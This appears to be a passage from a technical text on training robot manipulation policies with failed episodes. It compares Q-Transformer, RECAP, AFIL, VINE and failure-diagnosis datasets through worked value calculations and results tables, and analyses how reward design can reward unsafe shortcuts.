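Recordings of failures don't have to be staged, because a cloned policy running on its own fails often and every failure can be saved. To find out how useful such recordings are, Chebotar, Vuong and colleagues (2023), in *Q-Transformer*, trained a policy on about 38,000 successful demonstrations and about 20,000 failed episodes.

The data came from 13 of Google's mobile robots, each with one arm, a two-fingered gripper and a camera on its head. Operators steered them through more than 700 tasks, with at most 100 demonstrations per task. The robots then collected more episodes by running cloned policies. Chebotar and colleagues threw away every autonomous episode that succeeded, so that their method wouldn't train on more successes than the cloned policy they compared it with. The reward was 1 at the last step of each demonstration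 and 0 for each failed episode. Episodes averaged 35 steps, or about 12 seconds. Failures made up 34% of the data, twice their share in DROID.

### One update by hand

Unlike behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning uses rewards: it learns from stored episodes which actions lead to reward, without new trials. Q-Transformer does this with a Q-function. Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

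r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward for this step, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The discount γ is 0.98. With a single reward of 1 at the end, Q is roughly the probability of success, reduced by 2% for each remaining step. The first action of a 35-step success is worth about 0.98³⁴, or 0.50.

Suppose the open gripper is just above a cup. In a demonstration, the operator lowers it, while in a failed episode, the policy closes it before it reaches the cup. The network currently estimates that the best next action is worth 0.8 after lowering and 0.1 after closing. Neither step ends the episode, so the reward r is 0 for both.

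| Action above the cup | Calculation | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the gripper | 0 + 0.98 × 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Close it now | 0 + 0.98 × 0.1 | 0.10 |

In the previous step of the failed episode, the policy moved the gripper across the counter to the cup. The best action once the gripper is above the cup is worth 0.78, so the target for that move is 0.98 × 0.78, or about 0.77. The update uses the value of the best known next action, even though the robot took a different one. The good approach therefore keeps a high value, and only the early close gets a low one. This works only if the network treats the two moments above the cup as much the same situation.

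Finding the action with the highest estimated value is hard for a robot because each action consists of eight numbers: three for position, three for rotation, one for the gripper and one that ends the episode. Q-Transformer divides the range of each number into 256 bins, which gives 256⁸, or about 18 billion billion, possible actions. It therefore picks the numbers one at a time and scores only 8 × 256 = 2,048 options. Only the update for the last number includes the reward and the discount.

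Value also spreads back through an episode slowly, by one step per update. To speed this up, Chebotar and colleagues calculate the discounted reward each recorded episode earned from each step onward, and use it in place of the target whenever it is higher. For the failed episodes this reward is always 0, so their targets don't change.

### Actions missing from the data

The maximum is taken over every possible action, including those nobody tried. Suppose the network wrongly gives a sideways jab a value of 0.95. No stored episode contains the jab, so no outcome corrects the mistake, and the update passes the 0.95 back to earlier steps.

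Chebotar and colleagues deal with this by adding a conservative term to the training objective, which pulls the value of every action absent from the data towards 0. Zero is the lowest total reward that an episode can earn here. If the Q-function were a simple table, the value after training would be the usual target multiplied by

m = p / (p + α(1 − p)/255)

for a choice among 256 values, where p is how often the action occurs in that situation and α is the strength of the term, which they set to 1. An action that appears half the time keeps 99.6% of its value. One that appears 1% of the time keeps 72%, one that appears 0.1% of the time keeps 20%, and an untried action keeps nothing.

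A robot trained this way stays close to what it has seen. But the term pulls the values of the jab and a harmless untried detour towards the same 0, so, like cloning, it doesn't distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones.

### Results on the robots

Chebotar and colleagues tested four policies on 72 real tasks. RT-1, an earlier Google policy that clones demonstrations, trained only on the successes. The other three also trained on the failures. One of them, Decision Transformer, is a form of cloning in which the network also receives the reward earned in the rest of the episode, so a person can ask for a success at test time. Another, Implicit Q-learning (IQL), learns values from the recorded actions, then clones those actions with more weight on the better ones.

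| Task group | Tasks | Q-Transformer | Decision Transformer | IQL | RT-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing with a drawer | 18 | 64% | 49% | 11% | 17% |
| Opening and closing a drawer | 7 | 33% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Moving an object near a target | 47 | 71% | 40% | 60% | 58% |
| Reported average | 72 | 56% | 33% | 27% | 25% |

The reported average is the unweighted mean of the three task groups, so the seven drawer-opening tasks count as much as the 47 moving tasks. Weighting by the number of tasks gives about 66% for Q-Transformer, 43% for IQL, 42% for RT-1 and 39% for Decision Transformer. Q-Transformer is still well ahead. But of the other two methods that trained on the failures, IQL is now about level with RT-1, which didn't train on them, and Decision Transformer is slightly behind it.

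A larger run used everything the 13 robots had collected, including the autonomous successes, for a total of about 115,000 successes and 185,000 failures. Q-Transformer reached 88%, RT-1 82% and Decision Transformer 78%. Q-Transformer's lead over RT-1, which uses plain cloning, shrank to 6 points, although there was less room for improvement and each model was trained only once at this size. If the two tests used comparable tasks, adding 77,000 successes improved RT-1 more than adding failures and switching to a better algorithm did in the smaller run.

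### What the failures contributed

Discarding the autonomous successes makes this an unusually fair comparison, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the failures, because Q-Transformer differs from RT-1 in both its data and its algorithm. Isolating that effect would require training Q-Transformer on the 38,000 demonstrations alone. The team's ablations, which removed one component at a time, don't include that test.

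Most of the ablations used a simulated picking task, where about 8% of the episodes were human demonstrations and the rest were replays of them with added noise. Removing either the conservative term or the recorded rewards that speed up learning made performance collapse. With a more common kind of conservative term, the success rate fell to about 8%, the share of demonstrations in the data. Chebotar and colleagues suggest that the common version raises the value of every recorded action, including those that didn't lead to success. Learning from bad episodes therefore depends on how the algorithm is designed, but these tests don't measure how much the real failures added.

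It isn't obvious that the failed episodes should add much. In the cup example, closing the gripper early would get a value near 0 even without them, because the conservative term lowers the value of any action the operators didn't take. If the values were stored in a simple table, the robot would choose to lower the gripper with or without the failed episodes.

The failures probably help in other ways. Many contain good stretches, such as the move across the counter, that start from places the operators never recorded. The Q-function can join such a stretch to the end of a demonstration. Decision Transformer can't, because it labels the whole stretch with the episode's reward of 0, which may be why it gained less from the same episodes. Failures also show the network the situations a cloned policy drifts into. If no episode ever got out of such a situation, every action there has a value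 near 0, so the Q-function can help the robot avoid the situation but not get out of it.

### Why cloning the failures would hurt

Suppose 38 demonstrations and 20 failed episodes reach the point where the gripper is above the cup, and all 20 failures close the gripper early. A policy that perfectly imitated the combined data would close early 20 times out of 58, or 34% of the time. If a task had three such points, the policy would get through all of them 28% of the time. Because the failures have a reward of 0, a Q-function can learn from the same 20 recordings to assign a lower value to closing early.

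In a real robot dataset, some successful episodes contain bad attempts. Yin and Abbeel (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning Through Graph Search and Retrieval*, collected demonstrations of delicate tasks such as picking up a nut with tweezers. Every demonstration succeeded, but the operators often fumbled and tried again. Policies trained by behavior cloning repeated the fumbles. Sometimes they then copied the operator's second attempt and finished the task, but often they got stuck or drifted into unfamiliar situations.

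Yin and Abbeel's method links similar camera images from different episodes into one graph and counts how many steps separate each image from the goal. It then trains by behavior cloning, giving more weight to stretches that lead to the goal quickly and less to those that lead to a fumble. Recoveries keep their weight because, from a fumbled position, recovering was the best option in the data. A filter that keeps or drops whole episodes could not separate the fumble from the recovery. Over four real tasks, the average success rate was 57% for plain cloning, 63% for IQL and 85% for the graph method.

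### Thirty more demonstrations

Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) at Stanford made the case against autonomous data in *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?* They ran more than 10,000 real-world trials and over 100 hours of autonomous collection. In their main experiment, they trained a policy on a few human demonstrations, let it run, added its successful episodes to the data and trained again. They then checked whether a few more human demonstrations would have worked better.

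| Task | Few demonstrations | Same, plus the most autonomous successes tried | More demonstrations instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging tape on a hook (real) | 20: 44% | +320: 46% | 50: 80% |
| Putting a nut on a peg (real) | 50: 44% | +250: 64% | 100: 53% |
| Square nut on a peg (simulated) | 10: 15.5% | +500: 16% | 50: 44.5% |
| Soup can in a basket (simulated) | 2: 16.5% | +100: 45.5% | 5: 54.5% |
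| Book in a caddy (simulated) | 2: 40.5% | +100: 33% | 5: 51.5% |
| Stacking bowls (simulated) | 2: 50.5% | +100: 54% | 5: 83% |
| Mug on a plate (simulated) | 2: 58% | +100: 82.5% | 5: 79% |

Thirty more demonstrations of hanging tape raised the success rate by 36 points, while 320 autonomous successes raised it by 2. Human data did better on five of the seven tasks. The exceptions were the mug, where the gap is small enough to be chance, and the real nut, where 250 autonomous successes beat 50 extra demonstrations by 11 points. The results are therefore less one-sided than the group's claim that extra human data is significantly better than even ten times as much autonomous data.

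Mirchandani and colleagues also used the failures to decide what to record next, asking a person for full demonstrations from starting positions where the policy had failed. On both tasks they tried, these helped more than the same number of demonstrations from random positions, though on the square nut the advantage faded as they added more. Human demonstrations from random positions helped more than the same amount of autonomous data. Having the policy collect its own successes from the positions where it had failed worked no better than letting it start anywhere. Using failures this way requires a record of where the robot started but no Q-function.

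They then trained on the failures directly, using Implicit Diffusion Q-Learning (IDQL), a reinforcement learning method related to IQL. IDQL learns a Q-function from successes and failures, uses a cloned policy to propose several actions, and favours those with high values. It only matched a policy that cloned the successes alone, and did slightly better than one that cloned successes and failures together. Mirchandani and colleagues suggest that the dataset was too small to learn good values from camera images.

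Collecting the failures also took work because an oven mitt that the robot was supposed to hang on a hook got stuck or fell out of reach about once in 100 attempts, until the team tied a string to it. At that rate, someone would have to retrieve it about 200 times in 20,000 attempts. The team also had trouble labeling attempts as successes or failures. A classifier trained to tell whether the robot had folded a sock was wrong about 15% of the time, so the team moved to tasks where success was easy to detect.

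### Why the results differ

The number of tasks may explain the difference better than the amount of data. The 58,000 Google episodes used by Chebotar and colleagues cover 700 tasks, so they average only about 54 demonstrations and 29 failures per task. That is in the same range as the Stanford data from Mirchandani and colleagues, who had at most a few hundred episodes per task. A network that learns 700 tasks can use a failed attempt to fetch a can as practice at approaching a drawer, while a network trained from scratch on hanging tape can only learn more about that one task. Mirchandani and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for many tasks at once or for pretrained models.

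Reward labels probably don't explain the difference. Both teams used a single success-or-failure reward, and the Stanford detectors for the real tasks made almost no errors.

The failures in both studies came from cloned policies, but they may have differed in variety. Mirchandani and colleagues found that their policies' successful paths were straighter and more alike than human paths, and clustered around fewer starting positions. Failures of a policy trained on 20 demonstrations are probably repetitive too. The Google failures came from several policies working on many tasks.

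The algorithm matters too, and the two studies' results largely agree on this. At Google, IQL trained with the 20,000 failures did about as well as RT-1 trained without them, and at Stanford, IDQL only matched cloning. Yin and Abbeel's IQL policy clearly beat cloning on only one of their four real tasks. Chebotar and colleagues attribute IQL's performance in their simulated test to its policy staying too close to the recorded data. IDQL has a similar limit because it can choose only among actions that a cloned policy proposes, whereas Q-Transformer picks its actions directly from the Q-function.

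Other results are consistent with this. *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source* (Zhou, Ke and colleagues, 2023) used 6,500 episodes collected over 800 robot hours. Offline reinforcement learning generalised better than cloning on fast-moving tasks and where there was little data, but adding data didn't always help. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (Dong, Mirchandani and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two researchers with the Stanford study, attributes the difficulty to algorithms that can't learn effectively from autonomous data. If so, the data may still be useful, since better algorithms could be run on existing recordings.

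For a laboratory with one task and a few dozen demonstrations, recording more demonstrations is probably the better use of a day. A company whose robots already fail thousands of times a week across hundreds of tasks has more reason to keep the recordings of those failures.

### What a reward of zero records

In Chebotar and colleagues' data, a reward of 0 means that the robot didn't complete the task or didn't signal that it had finished. Like DROID's success mark, the reward doesn't record whether the robot caused any harm.

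In another experiment, the team replaced the task names in existing episodes with those of other, randomly chosen tasks and set the reward to 0, to teach the Q-function which tasks are possible in a scene. For example, a successful demonstration of opening a drawer could be relabeled as a failed attempt to pick up a can.

Learning from such rewards could even make a robot less careful than its operators. Suppose the operators carried a cup over an open laptop in 5% of episodes and around it in the rest, and finishing the task took 20 steps from there by the direct route and 30 by the detour. Discounting gives the direct route a value of 0.98²⁰, or 0.67, and the detour 0.98³⁰, or 0.55. The conservative term, applied to this one choice, reduces the 0.67 to 0.62. A clone would cross the laptop about 5% of the time, but a robot that follows the Q-function would cross it every time. Even if one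 crossing in ten ended with the cup on the keyboard and a reward of 0, the direct route's value would be about 0.56, still above the detour's.

The natural fix is a negative reward for harm, which requires someone to label the harmful steps. It also conflicts with the conservative term, which pushes the scores of untried actions towards the lowest possible total reward. If each harmful step had a reward of −1, that minimum would be −35 for a 35-step episode, and the robot would repeat a recorded collision before trying anything new. Engineers could leave the term's target at 0, but then an untried jab at someone's hand would score the same as a missed grasp.

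## Policies that learn from their own mistakes

Chebotar and colleagues trained on episodes that earlier policies had recorded. A team can also work in rounds, running each version of a policy on real tasks and training the next version on the results, including the failures. In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence published a method for this called RECAP ("RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies"). In π*0.6, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) tested it on making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

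### How RECAP scores an action

RECAP starts with a VLA that has already learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. The team trains it further on demonstrations of one task, then repeats four steps:

1. Robots run the current policy on the task, and people mark each episode as a success or a failure. In some episodes, an operator watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong.
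2. The team trains a value model on all the episodes collected so far for that task. It takes in the camera images and the instruction and predicts how the episode will turn out.
3. A program uses the value model to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected.
4. The VLA trains on all the actions, good and bad, together with their labels.

The reward is −1 at every step until the last, which earns 0 for a success and a large negative number for a failure. The value model learns to predict the sum of rewards from the current step onward, which in a successful episode equals minus the number of steps left. Unlike a Q-function, it scores only the situation, so it doesn't need to estimate the value of untried actions.

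The advantage of an action is how much better or worse it turned out than expected:

A = (r₁ + … + r_N) + V(later) − V(now)

V is the value model's prediction, and r is the reward at each of the N steps in between. On the collected episodes, Amin and colleagues set N to 50, which is one second for their robots.

Physical Intelligence (2025), in its announcement of the model, gives the example of a portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot picks it up at the wrong angle, it may struggle to insert it later, but the mistake was the grasp. Suppose the value model predicts 60 more seconds of work as the gripper closes. Counting in seconds instead of steps, the advantage might be:

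| Grasp | Predicted time left, one second later | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 55 seconds | −1 − 55 + 60 = +4 |
| Ordinary | 59 seconds | −1 − 59 + 60 = 0 |
| Crooked | 80 seconds | −1 − 80 + 60 = −21 |

The crooked grasp scores badly because earlier episodes with a crooked grasp took longer or failed. Unlike Decision Transformer, RECAP can label the robot's approach to the portafilter as good and the grasp that followed as bad, even though both happened in the same failed episode.

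Amin and colleagues set the dividing line so that about 40% of the rollout data counts as positive, rather than putting it at zero. With a line at +1, for example, only the straight grasp from the table would be positive, so the "negative" label covers ordinary actions as well as terrible ones. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they raised the line until only about 10% was positive, because training on good demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy.

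### Training on everything, running on the better part

The label goes into the VLA's input as a few words of text, and the rest of the training is ordinary cloning. When the robot is working, the input always contains the positive label. The effect on an action a is

π(a | positive) = π(a) × P(positive | a) / P(positive)

Suppose the data contains 100 grasps, half of them crooked, and the program labels 40 as positive. Of these, 38 are straight and 2 are crooked ones that the value model misjudged. A plain clone would grasp crookedly 50% of the time, while a policy given the positive label would do so 5% of the time (0.5 × 0.04 / 0.4).

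Engineers can strengthen this effect. Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the same network also learns to predict actions without it. The difference between its predictions with and without the label points toward better actions. Doubling the label's strength would cut the crooked grasps from 5% to about 0.3%, but Amin and colleagues found that high settings could make the robot's motions too aggressive, so they relied mainly on the dividing line.

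They also compared RECAP with two other ways of learning from the same T-shirt recordings. One, advantage-weighted regression, gives bad actions little weight instead of labelling them. It reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked more slowly than with RECAP. This suggests that keeping the bad actions helped, though the RECAP and regression policies started from different pretrained versions of the model.

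### Tasks, data and results

Amin and colleagues count the robots' experience in episodes. The last column below converts episodes to hours by assuming that each one lasted the task's full time limit, so the real totals are probably lower. The totals exclude the initial demonstrations for each task.

| Task | Time limit | Episodes without help | Episodes with corrections | Hours at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
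| T-shirts and shorts, two rounds | 200 seconds | 600 | 0 | 33 |
| 11 kinds of laundry | 500 seconds | 450 | 287 | 102 |
| Double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 | 429 | 47 |
| Cardboard boxes in a factory, two rounds | 600 seconds | 1,200 | 720 | 320 |

RECAP gives every correction the positive label, on the assumption that the operator acted well. The value model determines the labels for the rest of a corrected episode.

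The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. After practising on the robots, the model failed about half as often on varied laundry and espresso, and its successes per hour more than doubled. It already folded T-shirts reliably, but it became about 50% faster. Box assembly got slower after the first round, but after the second it was about twice as fast as at the start.

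In its announcement, Physical Intelligence makes the stronger claim that practice more than doubled the success rate on espresso. If the rate doubled and ended above 90%, it started at 50% or less, and failures fell at least fivefold. The halving of failures is the safer figure, and Amin and colleagues kept it in the version they presented at a robotics conference in July 2026.

How much the robots learned without human help is less clear. The T-shirt task used no corrections, so its gains came from rollouts alone. Amin and colleagues say the same of a test in which the policy had to stop folding shirts with the collar face down, but their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for it. The policy succeeded 97% of the time in that test after two rounds of 600 episodes.

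Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, ran RECAP without human corrections on real tasks and raised the success rate of π0.5 from 62.7% to 68.0%. Their own method, which uses learned models to compute a corrective action for each recoverable failure, raised it to 88.0%. RECAP was a rival method in this comparison, and they presumably ran it with much less data than Physical Intelligence had. Still, the result suggests that a robot gains more from a failure when something also shows it what to do instead.

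The trained robots made espresso for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence also reported on robots run by partner companies. Adding data from Weave, whose robots fold laundry, to the model's pretraining cut runs of missed grasps by 42% and human interventions by 50% per load. That test used ordinary supervised training rather than RECAP, so it shows that data from deployed robots helps, but not whether labelling their mistakes does.

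### A separate generator for failures

RECAP uses one network for good and bad actions. *Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) presents Adaptive Failure-Informed Learning (AFIL), which trains two action generators, one on successful episodes and the other on failed ones. Both generators use the same image and language features from π0.5.

π0.5 produces a motion by starting with random numbers and refining them in small steps. In AFIL, both generators propose a direction at every step, and the program combines them:

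direction = s − λf, where λ = α(1 − cos(s, f))

Here s is the success generator's direction and f is the failure generator's. Their cosine, cos(s, f), is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The strength α is normally 1. If s = (1, 0) and f = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6 and λ is 0.4, so the result is (0.76, −0.32). The motion still goes forward but bends away from the side where the failures went.

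The variable λ matters because successful and failed episodes often start the same way. While the arm is reaching for the cup, the two directions nearly agree, so λ is close to 0 and the failure generator has almost no effect. If they pointed in opposite directions, λ would be 2 and the combined step would be three times as long as s, which could exaggerate the motion, as strong guidance did in RECAP. When Zheng and colleagues raised α from 1 to 5, success at stacking cubes fell from 85% to 76%.

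They ran a pretrained VLA and saved the episodes that failed. A motion planner then generated corrected continuations for some of them. In simulation, the training data included 1,500 successes, 1,000 corrected failures and 1,500 raw failures. The averages below cover five tasks with 150 attempts each.

| Training data and guidance | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Successes only | 56% |
| Successes and corrected failures | 70% |
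| The same plus raw failures, with a fixed λ | 74% |
| The same plus raw failures, with a variable λ | 80% |

The corrected failures added 14 points and the raw failures added 10. On the two tasks where Zheng and colleagues left out the corrections, the raw failures still added 10 and 12 points, so raw failures help even when nothing shows the right action. Using half of the 1,500 raw failures gave about half of the gain on stacking cubes and more than four-fifths of the gain on a longer task.

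On a real arm, Zheng and colleagues trained the model with 50 raw failures and 50 successful or corrected episodes of picking up a yellow cube. Over 50 trials, it succeeded 92% of the time with the failure generator switched on and 50% with it off. Using the same network in both conditions isolates the effect of the guidance, but the test covered only one object in five starting positions.

Zheng and colleagues also tried a single generator that received the word "success" or "failure" with each instruction. It averaged 66%, worse than using no raw failures at all. RECAP also uses one network and a text label, but its labels work better, possibly because each covers about a second. Zheng and colleagues labelled whole episodes, so a good reach towards the cup counted as a failure if the robot later dropped the cup.

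### A planner that learns from failures

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations*, also found that a single policy did badly with whole-episode labels. Their system, VINE, divides the work between a planner that learns from both successes and failures and a controller that learns only from successes.

Before the robot moves, the planner writes out possible sequences of subgoals, such as "push the clock aside, put the sponge in the cabinet, close the cabinet". It predicts how the scene n will look after each subgoal and gives it a score:

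V(n) = P(the robot reaches success before failure | n)

In training, the target is 1 at the end of a successful episode and 0 at the end of a failed one. Each earlier subgoal gets the next one's score, slightly reduced. The planner picks the best-scoring sequence, and the controller carries it out.

In the cabinet task, the failures make it possible to tell which strategy works best. With a clock in the way, operators who pushed it aside succeeded in 20 of 21 attempts, those who picked it up in 9 of 19, and those who left it there in 1 of 20. If a team had instead recorded each strategy until it had 20 successes and discarded the failures, the three strategies would look equally good. A clone that chose among them at random would succeed about 49% of the time, even if it was as skilled as the operators. With the failures, the planner can learn to push the clock, which worked 95% of the time.

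Park and colleagues tested VINE in simulation on inserting plugs, with 232 successful and 218 failed demonstrations, and on packing a drawer, with 240 demonstrations in total.

| System | Failures in training? | Plug insertion | Drawer packing |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, a VLA | No | 48% | 68% |
| π0 conditioned on each episode's reward | Yes | 30% | 51% |
| VINE | No | 50% | 66% |
| VINE | Yes | 61% | 75% |

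In the last two rows, which give the fairest comparison, the failures add 11 and 9 points. On a physical arm, VINE beat π0 by 10 to 25 points, but Park and colleagues didn't test VINE without failures there, so some of that gain may come from planning itself.

The planner learns nothing about how the arm should move. If the controller bumps the clock while carrying the sponge, its training data contains no failures that could teach it how to respond. Planning is also slow, with a delay of about 24 seconds when the planner considers one option per step and about 33 when it considers five.

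### What each method needs

| | RECAP | AFIL | VINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of failures | The policy's own rollouts | The policy's own rollouts | Mostly human operators |
| Labels | Success or failure for each episode | Success or failure for each episode | Success or failure for each episode, plus subgoals |
| Reward | −1 per step and a large penalty for failure | None | 1 for success |
| Working policy | Needed to collect experience | Needed to produce failures | Not needed to collect data |
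| Use of failures at run time | A fixed "positive" label | A push away from likely failures | A choice among plans |

All three methods could use DROID's success labels, but most of its failures seem to lack instructions, which someone would have to write first.

Of the three methods, RECAP requires the most human work, because people have to judge outcomes, reset the scene and make corrections. But it is also the only one that uses failures to make the robot faster as well as more reliable.

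### Whether a robot's own failures are better

Zheng and colleagues argue that a policy's own failures are more useful than failures that researchers design in advance, because they are more varied and come from situations the policy reaches. That is plausible, since compounding errors lead each policy into different unfamiliar situations. But they didn't train AFIL on researcher-designed failures, so they haven't tested this claim.

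Park and colleagues' results, if anything, suggest the opposite. VINE gained clearly from failures that occurred while people were steering. In a separate test, they collected 600 rollouts from a trained policy, about two-thirds of them failures, and retrained on those. The average success rate rose only from 38.9% to 40.6%, and it fell on one of the four tasks. However, the tasks offered no choice between strategies, so the planner could make little use of what it learned. A fair test would train the same policy on equal numbers of its own failures and staged ones, then run it on the same tasks.

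A policy's own failures also lack variety. Zheng and colleagues classified 424 attempts from 150 failed episodes. In 63% the grasp failed, and in another 23% the robot attempted no action. The robot dropped the object while carrying it in only one attempt. These failures show what the policy usually gets wrong, but someone who wanted many examples of dropped objects would probably have to stage them.

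### Mistakes that an operator stops

None of Zheng and colleagues' categories covers collisions or damage. RECAP covers slightly more, because spilling the coffee or dropping the portafilter counts as failing the espresso task. Raters could add other harms to the definition of failure, and the value model would learn to predict them without any change to the method, as long as those harms occur in the recordings.

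Operators are there partly to prevent accidents, so an unsafe action can still end in a success. Suppose a robot can save 2 seconds by reaching across the place where a person is working. One time in 20, the arm heads for the person's hand and the operator takes over. This adds 10 seconds, but the robot then finishes the task, so the rater marks a success. The interruptions add an average of 0.5 seconds per trip, so the shortcut still saves 1.5 seconds. If the threshold for a positive label is +1 second, RECAP will label the shortcut positive and train the robot to take it.

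Without the operator, the robot would hit a hand on one in 20 trips using the same shortcut. If RECAP's data had included those collisions, each counted as a failure with a 200-second penalty, the average penalty would have been 10 seconds per trip, and RECAP would have labelled the shortcut negative. The value model measures how well the robot does with an operator standing by, which can be very different from how well it does alone.

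Episodes without an operator can include real accidents, but serious ones should be rare in tasks like folding T-shirts. Even if all 600 T-shirt rollouts were free of harm, the rule of three would only put the rate of harm below 1 in 200. RECAP's reward also favors speed, since it subtracts 1 for every step. A policy may get faster partly by pausing and fumbling less, but an arm that moves 1.5 times as fast hits with 2.25 times the energy.

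Operators could partly fix this with fairly little extra work by recording why they took over, since RECAP already requires corrections to be marked. If they took over to prevent harm, the training code could treat the episode as having failed at that moment. In the example above, the shortcut would then be labelled negative without anyone being hurt. This wouldn't help with near misses that the operator didn't notice.

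## Datasets built to contain failures

A policy's own failures are mostly missed grasps, and teams usually record little about them except that the attempt failed. Researchers can produce failures deliberately to get more variety or to know what caused each one. They can steer a real robot into a mistake, or use a program to disturb a simulated robot or to alter the record of a successful episode so that it describes a failure.

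Three teams that deliberately included failures in their datasets used those failures to train a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Given images of a robot, the model describes what went wrong or how to fix it. The policy that moves the robot doesn't train on the failed movements, so it doesn't learn to copy them.

### Staging failures on a real robot

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recorded the ViFailback dataset on ALOHA, a two-armed robot, for *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*. It has 5,202 episodes across 100 tasks, such as putting a marker in a cup, and 4,545 of the episodes are failures. People teleoperated the robot in 4,995 episodes. The other 207 are rollouts of π0.5, which the team had fine-tuned on the successful teleoperated episodes.

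Zeng and colleagues describe failures as a common by-product of teleoperation and policy testing, but most of these were probably deliberate. Even if all 207 rollouts failed, the operators still failed in at least 4,338 of 4,995 attempts, or 87%, at simple tasks such as putting a marker in a cup. By comparison, DROID's collectors marked about 17% of their episodes as unsuccessful.

Staging failures uses little robot time. Going by the team's table of episode lengths, the footage totals roughly 14 hours, not counting scene resets. But the operator has to guess how a policy would fail. A person pretending to miss a cup may move smoothly to the wrong place, while a policy might hesitate or drift on the way.

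### Recording the cause and the correction

ViFailback sorts failures into four types:

- **Task planning:** the robot goes for the wrong object or place, skips a step, or does the steps in the wrong order.
- **Gripper pose:** the gripper doesn't reach the right position or angle.
- **Gripper state:** the gripper doesn't open or close properly.
- **Human intervention:** an outside disturbance stops the task from continuing.

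People label each episode in three stages:

1. The annotator marks whether the task succeeded, the frame in which the failure was about to happen, the step that went wrong and the type of failure. A language model has already divided the task into steps, so this mostly takes clicks and sliders.
2. The annotator picks a correction from a list and draws it on the video frame. A red arrow means forward or backward, green means left or right, and blue means up or down. Other symbols show a rotation, the correct target, two things that should line up, an open or closed gripper, an arm that should hold still, and an arm or object that should go back to an earlier state.
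3. A large vision-language model turns these labels into a written explanation and advice, which a person then checks and corrects.

Suppose the gripper misses a marker and closes just to its left. The annotator would choose "gripper pose", select the frame before the gripper closes and draw a green arrow to the right. DROID's label for the same episode would be "not successful".

The team turned the labels into 58,128 questions with answers, such as which of four frames shows the start of the failure, and used most of them to train an open model with 8 billion parameters. The model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 38% to 94%, while the best of the 16 existing models they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 55%. Its accuracy on open-ended questions rose from 33% to 73%, compared with 40% for GPT-4o.

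Most of the gain came from locating failures and proposing corrections. GPT-4o was already 93% accurate at judging whether a task had failed. But if the test episodes have the same mix of successes and failures as the whole dataset, a model that always answered "failed" would score 87%. Only 80 of the 500 test episodes come from tasks that are absent from the training data, so the high scores mostly reflect performance on tasks seen in training.

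Zeng and colleagues estimate that each hour of labelling added 0.64 percentage points of accuracy on average. The model gained about 48 points across both kinds of question. If that average applies to the whole gain, labelling took about 75 hours, or a little under a minute per episode.

The team then had the trained model supervise π0.5 on three tasks from outside the dataset, such as putting a stapler in a drawer. At regular intervals, the model checked the last five seconds of video for failures. If it detected one, it drew symbols on the current camera image to show the correction. In one version, π0.5 had learned to follow the symbols, and in the other, a separate controller moved the gripper to the place they indicated.

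| | Successes without supervision | Successes with supervision |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 follows the symbols | 33 of 63 | 46 of 63 |
| A separate controller follows the symbols | 32 of 63 | 47 of 63 |

The policy made these mistakes by itself, so the model helped with failures that nobody had staged. However, the researchers compared supervision only with no supervision, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the supervisor giving the robot a second attempt.

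### Injecting faults in a simulator

*FailSafe* (Lin, Duan et al., 2025) fully automates the creation of failure examples for three tasks in the robot simulator ManiSkill: picking up, pushing and stacking cubes. A motion planner completes each task by moving the arm through a fixed series of poses. The program replaces one pose with a faulty one and leaves the others unchanged. The fault is a shift of up to 10 centimetres (assuming that the simulator's unit is the metre), a rotation of up to 57 degrees, or a pause. The program saves the episode only if the task then fails.

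For a shift or a rotation, it works out a recovery as follows:

1. It takes a pose P_d from the faulty path, starting from the tenth step, because a fault is hard to detect earlier.
2. It picks a random pose P_c from the correct path. It leaves out the first ten steps and the last three, which reduces the risk that the gripper will hit the object on the way.
3. The recovery action is the difference between the two, ΔA = P_c − P_d. It has seven numbers, for position, rotation and the gripper.
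4. It replays the task as A → P_d → P_c → B → C → D and keeps the recovery only if the task now succeeds.

For example, suppose a fault has moved the gripper 6 centimetres to the right, to (38, 6, 20) in centimetres, and the chosen pose on the correct path is (40, 0, 15). The recovery is then (2, −6, −5), which undoes the sideways error and also moves the arm forward and down towards the cube. A ViFailback arrow shows only a direction, whereas this recovery also gives the exact distance.

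The dataset has about 131,000 failure-recovery pairs and about 56,000 fault-free examples. One faulty path yields several pairs, so there are fewer distinct failures than pairs. Lin and colleagues trained a model on this data and used it to assist three VLAs. Every ten steps, the model checked for a failure and, if it found one, moved the arm before returning control to the VLA.

| VLA | Success rate alone | Success rate with the model | Extra successes in 75 runs |
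|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 14.7% | 37.3% | 17 |
| π0-FAST | 78.7% | 82.7% | 3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 90.7% | 98.7% | 6 |

The weakest policy gained the most, and three extra successes could easily be chance. The model also raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 53% to 71% on tasks with objects it hadn't trained on. Supervision added 4 to 9 seconds to each run.

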